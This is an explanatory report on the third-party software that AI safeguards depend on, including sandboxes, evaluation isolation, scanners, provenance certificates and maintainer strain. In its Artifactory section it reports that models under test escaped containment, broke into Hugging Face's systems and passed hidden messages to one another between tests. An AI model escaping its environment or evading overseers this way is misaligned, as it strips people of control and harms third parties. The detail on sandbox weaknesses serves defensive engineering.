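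The statement in Hugging Face's manual that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks is out of date. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has since added detection of malicious code in common model formats and now scans every public file on the site. ClamAV is an exception among general-purpose tools because its maintainer has adapted it for AI and publicly taken on scanning for an AI company.

Picklescan, by contrast, exists only to find dangerous pickle files. Matthieu Maitre started it, and Hugging Face, which had a similar tool, joined forces with him and Microsoft. In the same post, Hugging Face complained that open-source projects upstream and large technology firms had been "largely silent" on solving the pickle problem. Others have since started to help. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a scanner from the security company JFrog that examines any code it finds, because code in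 a model file is not always malicious. VirusTotal (2025), which checks suspicious files for the public, announced it was adding support for picklescan and two similar tools.

These scans mostly produce warnings. When Hugging Face finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or its scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file is safe.

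Companies that run picklescan themselves face a similar problem. Its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three possible results: 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it did and 2 if the scan failed. A script that rejects only files with a result of 1 would accept a file that made the scan fail.

Hugging Face would prefer people to stop using pickle. Its engineer Nicolas Patry developed safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without any instructions to run, and the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it. Where a company can choose the format, safetensors is better than scanning because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of dangerous functions. But so many existing models and tools use pickle that Hugging Face has decided not to ban it for now.

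### Software for testing dangerous models

Evaluators sometimes test whether a model can break into computers or escape from a sandbox. The sandboxes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes for such tests plug into Inspect, its free testing program. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it.

Inspect's built-in sandbox is Docker. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect checks that Docker is new enough to have the features it needs, but not that it has the latest security updates. The user is responsible for updating Docker, the runc program underneath and the host's operating system. AISI also warns that a capable model may gain full administrator rights within its container. If it does, its isolation from the host depends on the shared kernel and the container software.

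When Inspect writes the Docker configuration, it turns off the container's network. A configuration supplied by the user replaces Inspect's entirely, and Docker gives containers internet access by default. That default is convenient for web developers, but an evaluator who forgets the line that turns the network off could give a model with hacking skills access to the internet.

The default container image, the bundle of files from which a container starts, can also change without notice, because Inspect requests it by a name that the publisher can later attach to a newer version. AISI suggests pinning the image by its fingerprint, which prevents unannounced changes, but someone then has to update the pin to get fixes.

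For larger tests, evaluators often use Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Google created it to run ordinary online services, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts it. UK AISI maintains the add-on that connects Inspect to Kubernetes. Its *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* describes the add-on as a useful example that was built for the institute's own systems and that other organisations may need to adapt. Other groups maintain some of the alternatives. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* credits Meridian with the add-on for Modal, a commercial cloud service, and the Vector Institute with one for Podman, a rival to Docker.

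METR runs its tests on a platform called Hawk, which uses Inspect and Kubernetes. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, Hawk by default blocks agents from reaching the internet or other test runs. Cilium, open-source networking software for Kubernetes, enforces both limits. METR warns users not to assume that anything besides these network rules separates a run from other workloads in the same cluster. A flaw in Cilium or a mistake in the rules could therefore let an agent in one test reach another.

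Hawk's protection against escapes to the host depends on a separate setting. At the "standard" level, many containers use runc and share the host's kernel, unless the operator or the test's author has chosen something else. At the "strict" level, Hawk uses gVisor or, where the operator has set it up, a virtual machine on Amazon's Nitro system. METR's platform thus uses several of the same isolation designs as coding agents, together with Kubernetes and Cilium.

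### Certificates behind provenance labels

Provenance labels help people recognise AI-made images, video and sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, publishes the main standard for them. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a signed record, stored in the file, that can show which tool made the file, when, and whether AI was involved. If someone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches.

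The signature alone doesn't show who made it, so C2PA relies on certificate authorities, companies that confirm who owns a signing key. C2PA (2025) chose X.509, a certificate system already in use for decades. DigiCert (2025), which built its business on securing websites, software and devices, is one of the first authorities on C2PA's approved list. SSL.com is another, according to its guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*.

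OpenAI adds C2PA labels to the images its models make. Software that reads a label checks whether the signature matches the file and whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's list. A label that passes both checks is "trusted". One that passes only the first is "valid", which means nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but the signer could be a forger. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's assessment, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

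Certificates also expire. To keep old labels useful, a separate time-stamping service can sign a fingerprint of the record along with the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that this lets software confirm that a certificate was valid when the tool used it, even if it has since expired or been revoked.

Changes to the lists can cause trouble. C2PA used an interim list of certificates in its early years and froze it on 1 January 2026. It directs the public to a checking tool, Verify, to find out whether a label is trusted, but the Content Authenticity Initiative describes Verify as still using the frozen list. If that is still true, Verify would not recognise a signer that appears only on the new list.

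A flaw in a product that signs files can be just as damaging. In September 2025, Nikon suspended the service behind the labels on its Z6 III camera and stopped issuing certificates after the photographer Adam Horshack found a security flaw, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported. The certificate system could not detect that a genuine camera was producing signatures that people shouldn't trust.

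Labels are also easy to lose, because screenshots and some uploads remove the signed record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a second layer, an invisible watermark called SynthID that is more likely to survive such changes. Google DeepMind developed SynthID, so OpenAI now depends on a direct competitor for part of this safeguard.

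### A partial list of dependencies

The table includes only dependencies that the organisations using or maintaining them have documented publicly. It leaves out attestation and most of the libraries that content filters depend on, because AI companies have published too little about which of these they use to protect their own models.

| Safeguard | Dependency | Maintainer | Original purpose | What is lost if it stops |
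|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's content filter | Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Screening conversations with AI models | Improvements to the classifier; existing copies still run |
| Cloudflare's content filter | Workers AI | Cloudflare | Running AI models for customers | All verdicts; requests stop if any category is set to block |
| Hugging Face's malware scan | ClamAV | Cisco | Finding viruses in ordinary files | Detection of new malware |
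| Hugging Face's pickle scan | pickletools | Python's developers | Inspecting pickle files | A way to list a file's imports without running it |
| UK AISI's Inspect | Docker | Docker, Inc. | Packaging and running applications | The built-in sandbox; users have to switch to an add-on |
| METR's network isolation | Cilium | Open-source contributors | Connecting containers in data centres | The rules that keep agents offline and test runs apart |
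| C2PA's provenance labels | Certificate authorities, such as SSL.com | Each authority | Securing websites and software | New certificates, which products need for "trusted" labels |
| OpenAI's watermarks on images and audio | SynthID | Google DeepMind | Marking media made with Google's AI | The signal most likely to survive a screenshot |

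## How quickly are flaws fixed, and do the fixes reach the safeguards?

A flaw in a dependency stays open until the maintainer releases a fix and the company running the safeguard installs it. The maintainer may take time to write the fix, and those who use the dependency may take time to notice the new version and switch to it. For the software that isolates AI agents, the longest documented delays come after the fix is released.

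The best evidence comes from Andronchik and Lokhmakov. They tested what five sandbox products expose, and also looked up how flaws in the underlying software were discovered and when each product received the fixes.

### Five products and their engines

The study distinguishes a sandbox product from its engine, the software that does the isolating. The engine usually comes from another organisation, though gVisor is both product and engine. The study also covers microsandbox, which runs on libkrun, a library for creating lightweight virtual machines.

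For each engine, the researchers searched public vulnerability databases and the projects' own notices from the two years up to 20 May 2026. They then checked which engine version each product installs by default. They considered the case of a company that runs untrusted code, such as a script written by an agent, on its own machines. They did not test any attacks.

| Product | Engine | Engine CVEs in two years | Engine version in May 2026 |
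|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B | Firecracker | 2 | Self-hosted: unchanged for 399 days; hosted by E2B: not visible to outsiders |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | gVisor | 3 | Current |
| Daytona | runc | 4 | Current in the default installation |

Seven of the 11 CVEs could help a program escape to the host: all four in runc, both in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor.

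Over the same two years, the Linux kernel received about 3,500 CVEs, or nearly five a day. That is about 300 times the engines' count, but the ratio overstates the difference in danger because the kernel team assigns CVEs so freely and many of the flaws concern features that a given server never uses. The total also depends on the date of the count. For the sample month of May 2025, it rose from 28 to 86 within six weeks as the databases caught up.

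How much a kernel flaw matters depends on the engine. The study's example is two flaws in vsock, a channel between virtual machines and their host. Both affect runc directly, but they affect a microVM only through its own kernel and mostly don't affect gVisor, which doesn't pass vsock requests on. But a company can hardly investigate five kernel flaws a day to find the few that apply to its sandbox, so installing kernel updates on a regular schedule is more realistic.

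### Old engines in new installations

The maintainers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor normally publish a flaw and its fix on the same day. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately, and the maintainers announce it once the fix is ready. The measured delay between disclosure and fix is therefore zero almost by definition. It leaves out the time the maintainers spent working on the fix in private, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against reading it as a sign of quality.

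gVisor's developers do things in a different order. For its four most recent CVEs, they released the fix between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared. The researchers consider this better for users than same-day publication, since anyone who installs every release has the fix long before the flaw becomes public. But a company that stays on an older version gets no public warning for months, while an attacker who reads gVisor's open code could spot the change and work out what it repaired.

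Arrakis shows how long the downstream delay can get. Its developers pinned Cloud Hypervisor to an exact version on 4 February 2025 and had still not changed it 471 days later, by which time Cloud Hypervisor had put out 12 more releases. One release in February 2026 fixed a critical flaw that could leak data from the host. Another in May fixed a flaw that could let a program break out of the microVM.

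The figure of 471 days somewhat overstates the danger, because no Cloud Hypervisor release in the first 381 days fixed a published flaw. Arrakis was missing a known security fix for about 90 days, which is still a long time for a product meant to contain untrusted code. The pin is a single line in an installation script, and nothing updates it automatically.

Companies that ran E2B on their own machines got a version of Firecracker from April 2025 by default. Firecracker's maintainers fixed a serious flaw on 7 April 2026, but E2B's default installation still lacked the fix 44 days later. The flaw might allow an escape from the virtual machine, though no one has published a complete attack using it.

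Daytona was up to date, although it has the weakest isolation of the five. Users following its instructions install Docker, which includes a recent copy of runc. A company choosing a sandbox therefore has to check how the product gets updates as well as how strong its isolation is.

It also has to check which copy of the engine it is running. Ubuntu, like many Linux distributions, tends to keep older versions of software and copy important fixes into them. For three runc flaws published in November 2025, Ubuntu decided that copying the fixes into its standard runc package would be "too intrusive", but a separate Ubuntu package did get them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed in an earlier version of their work that Daytona used the standard package, and corrected this after rereading the installation instructions.

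### What a clean record is worth

On paper, libkrun has the best record in the study, with no published CVEs. The researchers refuse to rank it for this reason. They found no public programme of fuzzing, a technique that feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and no academic study of libkrun's security. The lack of CVEs may mean that libkrun is sound or that people haven't looked very hard for flaws.

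Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the component with the escape flaw, but their automatic checks only confirmed that the programs could be built and never ran them. Someone from the security team of Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolation, found the flaw by inspecting the code. Among the engines, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with results that outsiders could follow. Amazon may well test Firecracker privately, but customers can't verify that.

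Hosted services are even harder to assess. E2B also runs sandboxes for customers on its own servers, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't see which version of Firecracker it uses there. That version could be newer than the one in the self-hosted product. Customers have to ask which version is in use, and ideally get the answer written into the contract.

The study covers only five products at one point in time, and any of them may have been updated since. It is evidence that long downstream delays happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are across the industry.

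### The package store in OpenAI's test environment

Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied flaws for which fixes already existed. In July 2026, however, OpenAI encountered flaws in ordinary office-grade infrastructure that the maintainer did not know about, so it had no fix for them.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and it had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access but needed to install software packages. OpenAI let them do this through Artifactory, a JFrog product that downloads packages from public registries and stores copies for later use. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own servers.

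Artifactory was the only permitted network route out of the environment. It had its own internet access so that it could fetch packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

### How the repairs went

The first repair came before the break-in at Hugging Face. The models' heavy use crashed Artifactory late on 4 July, and OpenAI's staff found signs of tampering when they investigated. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that it took the service offline on 5 July and reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July.

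No patch was available yet, so OpenAI relied on its own workarounds. It rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and withdrew a login that many test runs had shared. It resumed the tests on 7 July. From 8 July, the models used a separate flaw that these measures didn't cover, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI restarted too early, partly because of poor communication inside the company. One of its teams had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant for containment. They treated the problem as a known flaw in a useful service. If they had known that models had been getting out for weeks, they would have had good reason to ask whether the service belonged there at all.

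An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate again, and by the next day it had linked its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests and blocked its research sandboxes from using Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment.

The investigation also found the kind of delay that the sandbox study describes. On 19 July, a machine hosting Artifactory was still running a Linux kernel with a recent, publicly known vulnerability, which the models also used. Kernel CVEs normally appear only after a fix is out, so OpenAI had probably not installed an available update.

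OpenAI did not name Artifactory when it disclosed the incident on 21 July, so Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) referred that day only to "internally hosted third-party software". Withholding the name was reasonable while JFrog was still working on a patch, because many other organisations use the product. JFrog announced its fix on 27 July, and OpenAI named the product a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog had confirmed the fix.

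If the late-July releases were the first to repair the flaw that OpenAI had reported on 6 July, JFrog took about three weeks. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) is more flattering. It says OpenAI was running a "fully patched" system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't specify the event. OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory within two days of the crash on 4 July, but the models got through the rebuilt version on 8 July. The claim can at most be true of the flaws that OpenAI knew about at the time.

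The late-July fixes were also incomplete, so a customer who installed that release and then stopped updating was still exposed. On one of JFrog's version lines, the fixes arrived in version 7.146.34, according to *CVE-2026-65925*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* lists another flaw that affects versions before 7.146.35. OpenAI's models had exploited that flaw, according to the company's technical report. Lutra Security's *Potential package cache integrity issue in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) records that JFrog published a further flaw on 12 August and credited an OpenAI employee with finding it.

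JFrog had already updated the copies of Artifactory it hosts for customers. Customers who ran their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install each release themselves.

### Four days from patch to attack

On 28 August, JFrog released a fix for another flaw, CVE-2026-82329, which could give an outsider administrator rights over Artifactory in its default configuration. JFrog rated the flaw critical. By 1 September, the security company watchTowr had seen attackers using it, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes.

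Even careful customers could have missed this fix. JFrog had released a patch for other flaws on 25 August, but the website HOL warned that the patched versions were still vulnerable to the new flaw. A company that had updated on Tuesday had to update again on Friday. By comparison, Arrakis went about 90 days without a critical fix to its engine, and E2B's self-hosted version went at least 44. Attackers may be less interested in those products than in Artifactory, but a company can't assume so.

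Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, customers must now log in to get new self-hosted versions and full release notes. JFrog also withheld details of several serious flaws fixed on 26 October to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. This may slow attackers down, but it also gives customers less information for deciding whether an update can wait. The safest response is to install every security release promptly, regardless of how much detail the notes include.

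### Was the product or its role at fault?

JFrog's Artifactory had serious flaws, some of which threatened customers who were using it as JFrog intended. The September attacks did not require an unusual test environment, and JFrog was still releasing security fixes in November. Treating the whole incident as misuse would be unfair to OpenAI.

Still, the role that OpenAI gave Artifactory was the larger problem. Artifactory fetches packages from the internet and distributes them, so it needs the internet access that the test environment was supposed to deny. A flaw that would be a routine security bug at an ordinary software company gave models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills a way out of that environment. OpenAI repaired one flaw, and within two days the models were using another.

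Some of what went wrong didn't require a flaw. The models shared what they had learned across separate tests by leaving messages for each other in Artifactory. JFrog points out that permission to upload files was enough to turn the product into a shared memory. A patch can't remove that risk from a product meant to store files. Whoever designs the test environment has to decide whether the models should be able to write to a shared service.

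OpenAI's main lesson is that security controls must be independent, so that if one fails, the others still work. It now requires high-risk code from its models to run in virtual machines. Two separate sets of network restrictions apply, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that models can still reach. In the first weeks after the incident, it acknowledged that the stricter controls were slowing its research.

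For a package store, independence could mean a separately run firewall that lets the store contact only the registries it needs. An attacker who took over the store would still have to get past the firewall, which the store's own software doesn't control. The firewall could have flaws too, but the attacker would have to find one, and the company would have more time to install the next patch.

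## What happens when a feature is withdrawn, changed or goes down?

A safeguard can also stop working because a maintainer deliberately changes or withdraws something it needs, or because a service goes down. Apple, Ubuntu and Google have made such changes in recent years, for reasons that had little to do with AI safeguards.

### Apple's deprecated command

On a Mac, Codex launches its commands with `sandbox-exec`, which applies a Seatbelt profile. Apple's manual page for the tool, *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017), marks it as deprecated and directs developers to the App Sandbox, but gives no removal date. Developers use it anyway, and a commenter in the forum discussion *macOS's Little-Known Command-Line Sandboxing Tool* recalled that Homebrew, a package manager for the Mac, had used it during builds and installations for at least six or seven years.

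Bazel, a tool for building software, also uses `sandbox-exec`. When a user reported in 2019 that Bazel's sandbox no longer blocked the network, the developers feared that Apple had finally withdrawn the feature. The cause was a bug they could fix, so they kept using the command, though they knew Apple might remove it one day. VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges* explains that when `sandbox-exec` can't run, Bazel can continue building with a weaker method. This method catches some accidental file access, but the operating system doesn't enforce it.

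Others think removal is unlikely. In a forum discussion begun by the developer simonw, the commenter mike_hearn argued that Apple couldn't remove Seatbelt without breaking Chrome, which would damage a business relationship and invite lawsuits. Another commenter pointed out that Apple's own system software relies on Seatbelt.

These are good reasons to expect the kernel mechanism to survive, but an agent also depends on the `sandbox-exec` command and the language used to write its profiles. Apple could drop the command and keep the mechanism, in which case OpenAI would have to call Seatbelt's library directly, as browsers do. A change to the profile language would be harder to deal with.

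Apple has made no promises about that language. In *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developers of the package manager Lix reported in March 2025 that a profile listing too many paths caused a crash. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, replied that custom profiles were unsupported because Apple had never documented the language for outsiders. Quinn added that Apple's engineers regularly have to choose between improving such internal parts and keeping other companies' products working.

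Quinn suggested trying the App Sandbox, which code outside an ordinary app can also use. In simonw's discussion, mike_hearn also recommended it for AI agents, because Apple then has to keep the rules correct as macOS changes. The commenter had recently found a flaw in one company's agent sandbox, which used Seatbelt directly and didn't protect settings files in the user's home folder. But simonw had tried and failed to solve the problem with Apple's current tools and documentation.

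### What Apple changed in macOS 27

The Eclectic Light Company's *Deprecations and removals from Golden Gate* (2026) lists what Apple is retiring in macOS 27. `sandbox-exec` isn't on the list, but the list covers only the changes its author knew about in June.

However, Apple did withdraw a related part of Seatbelt, the ready-made profiles it offered developers, such as one that blocks internet access. Janiyan (2026) reported in *sandbox-darwin.c* that Apple, in its manual, now forbids these profiles in programs built with the macOS 27 developer kit and warns that the system will kill any process that tries to use one.

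OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other machines, used one of these profiles to confine part of itself. OpenSSH stopped compiling with the new kit, and a user noticed on 9 June, during beta testing. In August, its developers proposed a fix that checks whether the profile exists and leaves the sandbox out if it doesn't. When Janiyan tried the fix on the macOS 27 beta, OpenSSH compiled without the sandbox having to be turned off by hand. The fix turns a change that failed closed into one that fails open, so people who compile OpenSSH on a new Mac get a working program with one protection fewer.

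Ingo Schwarze, who maintains mandoc, a program that displays manual pages, deleted its macOS sandbox. In *sandbox-darwin.c*, Schwarze (2026) worried that users would see security code written for their system and not realise that it no longer did anything. Apple had adopted mandoc in 2022, but Schwarze couldn't recall anyone at Apple getting in touch. Apple had deprecated the underlying function in macOS 10.8, released in 2012, but that general warning didn't specify which part would stop working, or when.

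OpenSSH and mandoc are not AI safeguards, and no AI agent's sandbox is known to have failed because of this change. Agents such as Codex write their own profiles, as Chrome does, so the episode fits the theory that Apple avoids breaking Chrome. It also suggests that Apple won't necessarily take the same care with smaller projects. AI companies are probably safest using only the parts of Seatbelt that Chrome needs.

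### Small changes on the Mac

A sandbox can break even when Apple removes nothing. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, reported that every sandboxed command was failing on macOS 26.5 without an error message. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, the user suggested that zsh, the shell that runs the commands, had begun reading several hardware settings at startup and that Cursor's profile didn't allow this.

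Cursor's staff confirmed that zsh fails under a very strict profile, but it worked on their machine under the profile Cursor actually uses. The problem then disappeared for the user too, and nobody found the cause.

The sandbox had failed closed, meaning the commands didn't run. But the staff suggested turning it off so that people could get back to work in the meantime, and a fail-closed safeguard protects people only if they put up with the interruption instead of disabling it.

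In another case, from February 2026, Cursor's command-line agent told some Mac users that its sandbox was unavailable and fell back to a mode in which they could still approve commands, but without full isolation. Users had no advance warning, and the discussion, *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, gives no cause. One user restarted the terminal and no longer saw the message. The user then told the agent to create a file outside the project folder and chose to run the command in the sandbox. The command succeeded, which left the user unsure whether the sandbox was doing anything. If it wasn't, this was the worse kind of failure, because the user no longer saw a warning. However, this is a single report, and Cursor's staff did not confirm it in the thread.

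### Ubuntu's restriction on namespaces

Ubuntu's developers stopped bubblewrap from working in order to make Ubuntu more secure. Bubblewrap builds its sandboxes with user namespaces, which let an ordinary program act as administrator inside a confined environment. That also gives the program access to parts of the kernel it couldn't otherwise reach. According to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, attackers have repeatedly used this access to exploit kernel flaws.

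Ubuntu's developers limited user namespaces with AppArmor, a part of the kernel that applies rules to individual programs. In version 24.04, any program can create a user namespace, but it gets no extra powers inside unless an AppArmor profile grants them. Bubblewrap needs those powers to set up its restricted view of the disk and network.

Loutfi (2023) announced the feature on 9 October 2023 in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*. It was optional at first, so developers had about six months before Ubuntu 24.04 turned it on for everyone. Ubuntu's developers also searched their whole software archive for programs that would break. They wrote profiles for those with a legitimate need, and for popular outside software such as Chrome, Discord and Slack.

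Ubuntu's developers decided not to exempt bubblewrap from the restriction on unprivileged user namespaces. Garcia, in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, explains that bubblewrap comes with every Ubuntu desktop and can start any program inside a new namespace. If bubblewrap had been exempt, malware could have used it to start itself and avoid the restriction. An AI company wants bubblewrap for the same ability, since an agent may need to run almost any command.

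The restriction disrupted a protection in Cockpit, a tool for managing servers through a web browser. Cockpit used a user namespace to isolate its web server and browser, and its developer Martin Pitt called this isolation "absolutely crucial for its security". Pitt found the problem while testing an early version of 24.04. John Johansen, who works on AppArmor, replied that the change was intentional and offered to include a profile for Cockpit. Johansen also wrote that the rules would gradually tighten, so programs with a profile today may need further changes.

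Claude Code and Codex did not exist yet, so nobody could have asked for an exemption for them. Their makers adopted bubblewrap after the restriction was in place. Six months' notice helps developers of existing software, but a company that builds a safeguard later has to find out about old changes itself.

### What AI companies advise on Ubuntu

This has since improved. According to OpenAI, Ubuntu 25.04 includes an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap, and a normal installation should work. On 24.04, users have to load a profile themselves. OpenAI recommends trying this first, and suggests the command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine only if the profile is unavailable or doesn't help. Anthropic also recommends a profile, which exempts bubblewrap but not the commands it runs.

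In March 2026, Codex's sandbox began to fail on some Ubuntu machines after version 0.115.0 switched to a copy of bubblewrap that OpenAI supplied with the product. The exemption in Ubuntu's profile applies only to bubblewrap at `/usr/bin/bwrap`, so it didn't cover OpenAI's copy. After users reported the errors, OpenAI changed Codex on 17 March to use the system's copy whenever there is one.

Some system copies of bubblewrap were old and rejected an option that Codex passed, so OpenAI had to stop using that option with older versions. OpenAI could control which version Codex ran by supplying its own copy, but it still depended on Ubuntu's rules about which programs could create a sandbox.

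OpenAI's notes on these bugs describe a sandbox that failed to start, not commands that escaped it. Another agent also failed closed on Ubuntu 24.04, where it couldn't run commands and asked people to run them by hand. In *Linux sandbox*, a discussion of the problem on Google's developer forum, one user thought the namespace restriction was very likely the cause. Another asked whether there was a supported way to turn the sandbox off.

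Claude Code can fail open. A user's blog post, *Unblocking Claude Code Sandbox bwrap issue* (2026), describes a sandbox that kept stopping with a bubblewrap error until the user added an AppArmor profile. When the error occurs, the command hasn't run, but Claude may then retry it outside the sandbox.

The user or the classifier usually has to approve such a retry. According to Anthropic, though, it goes ahead without a prompt in the mode that bypasses permissions, or if the user has an existing rule that allows the command, such as one for every use of the download tool `curl`. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should therefore turn these retries off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, and should also configure Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start.

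### The end of Perspective

Google is about to close Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a piece of text is. Publishers and online platforms have used it to moderate comments. AI researchers have also used it to filter language models' training text and to measure how often the finished models write something abusive.

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will end the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved, and that it won't offer direct help with moving to another service. Users had almost a year's notice; qixils (2026) posted Jigsaw's message to them in *Add Perspective API* on 8 January.

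Some users still learned of the closure by chance. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, one person reported noticing it while switching off the Perspective plugin. Others in the thread, *Discourse Google Perspective API*, recommended using a general language model instead, which would also be an outside service that can change. One member who had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate learned from the thread that it was already several versions out of date.

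Perspective is still running, so no AI safeguard is known to have failed because of its closure. In January, programs will stop getting scores from it. A filter that treats unscored text as harmless will then let it through (fail open), while one that holds unscored text for review will block it (fail closed). Operators can find out which kind they have by blocking their connection to Perspective before Google closes the service.

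Researchers who used Perspective for measurement also won't be able to compare a new tool's scores directly with the old ones. Their results had already shifted when Google retrained the model without announcing it. To help with later comparisons, researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

### A network outage

Outages come without warning. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and on 18 November 2025 a fault there made many of them, including ChatGPT, unreachable for about three hours. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used by its bot detector, and the software that handles web traffic couldn't load the larger file.

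No AI safeguard is known to have failed in this outage, but several of Cloudflare's other protections did. Access, a service that guards companies' internal applications, failed closed, meaning that most people couldn't log in. The email filter failed partly open. Messages kept arriving, but the filter detected spam less accurately because it had lost one of its sources of information about senders. On an older version of the traffic software, the bot detector kept running but gave every visitor the same score, so websites that blocked suspected bots could turn away real people.

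An outage that takes down both a chatbot and its filter does little harm to safety, because nobody can use the chatbot. The danger is greater when a company runs the model on its own servers and rents the filter or the log store from someone else. The model can then keep answering while the safeguard is down, unless the company has set it to stop.

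## How overstretched are the maintainers, and has AI made it worse?

Many open-source maintainers were short of time and money long before AI models could find software flaws. Since early 2026, the models have been good enough at this that people using them send some projects several times as many security reports as in 2024. Many of these reports describe real bugs, and a person still has to check every report. One of the affected projects is the Linux kernel, which every Linux sandbox for AI agents depends on.

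### How burnout becomes a security problem

An exhausted maintainer takes longer to confirm reported flaws, write fixes and publish releases, so users stay exposed for longer. Attackers have also become faster. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, the kernel developer Kroah-Hartman gives the average time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018 and minus 7 days in 2026, meaning that the first attack on the flaws attackers use now comes, on average, about a week before the fix.

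A worn-out maintainer may also be more willing to accept help from a stranger, which is how the attacker behind the xz backdoor became a co-maintainer.

A project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. A common estimate is the fewest contributors who together made half of the project's changes. By this estimate, the bus factor is one for curl, a data-transfer tool and library that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had made 20,000 of its 37,604 recorded changes, or 53%, by 17 January 2026 (Stenberg, 2026).

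That figure overstates how much curl depends on Daniel Stenberg today, because the count goes back to 1999. He made the last 1,000 of those changes in about ten months, out of probably around 3,000 across the whole project, and several other maintainers also know the code. By contrast, nearly half of the npm packages with more than a million monthly downloads have a single maintainer, according to BriefGlance's *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2026).

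### What maintainers report in surveys

Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed more than 400 of them in 2024. About 60% were unpaid, and 60% had quit a project or considered quitting. 44% cited burnout as a reason. Tidelift had a commercial interest in the subject, and unhappy maintainers may have been more likely to answer, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. They also have little bearing on software such as gVisor, whose main developers work for Google.

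The Linux Foundation has since asked 234 contributors and maintainers about AI. They estimated that about a quarter of the code changes they receive are low-quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The estimates include good changes written with AI, so they don't measure wasted effort. But maintainers of the large projects said burnout was now their main worry about AI-assisted work, while those of smaller projects still worried most about code quality.

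### Two projects that ran out of maintainers

Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a library that many programs use to read XML, a common format for structured data. In *Stepping down* (Wellnhofer, 2021), he wrote that he had never really asked for the job. He had funded his work with Google's rewards for finding and preventing security flaws, and he resigned when that income began to dwindle.

Wellnhofer later returned, but on different terms. According to the Linux news site LWN, he decided to treat reported vulnerabilities like any other bug. He would make them public at once and drop the deadlines for fixing them, leaving fixes until someone had time. He also stopped maintaining a sister library, libxslt, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever maintain it again.

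In late 2025 he left libxml2 as well. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reproduces the notice he put in the code, in which he warned of known security issues and called it "foolish to use this software to process untrusted data". Hackaday's *libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* (2025) reported that two new developers had taken over by 23 December.

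At least one AI safeguard probably depends on libxml2. ClamAV, the antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, has long used the library to read some file formats. Malware scanners process untrusted data, which is the use the notice warned against. There is no public sign that anyone has attacked Hugging Face's scanner this way.

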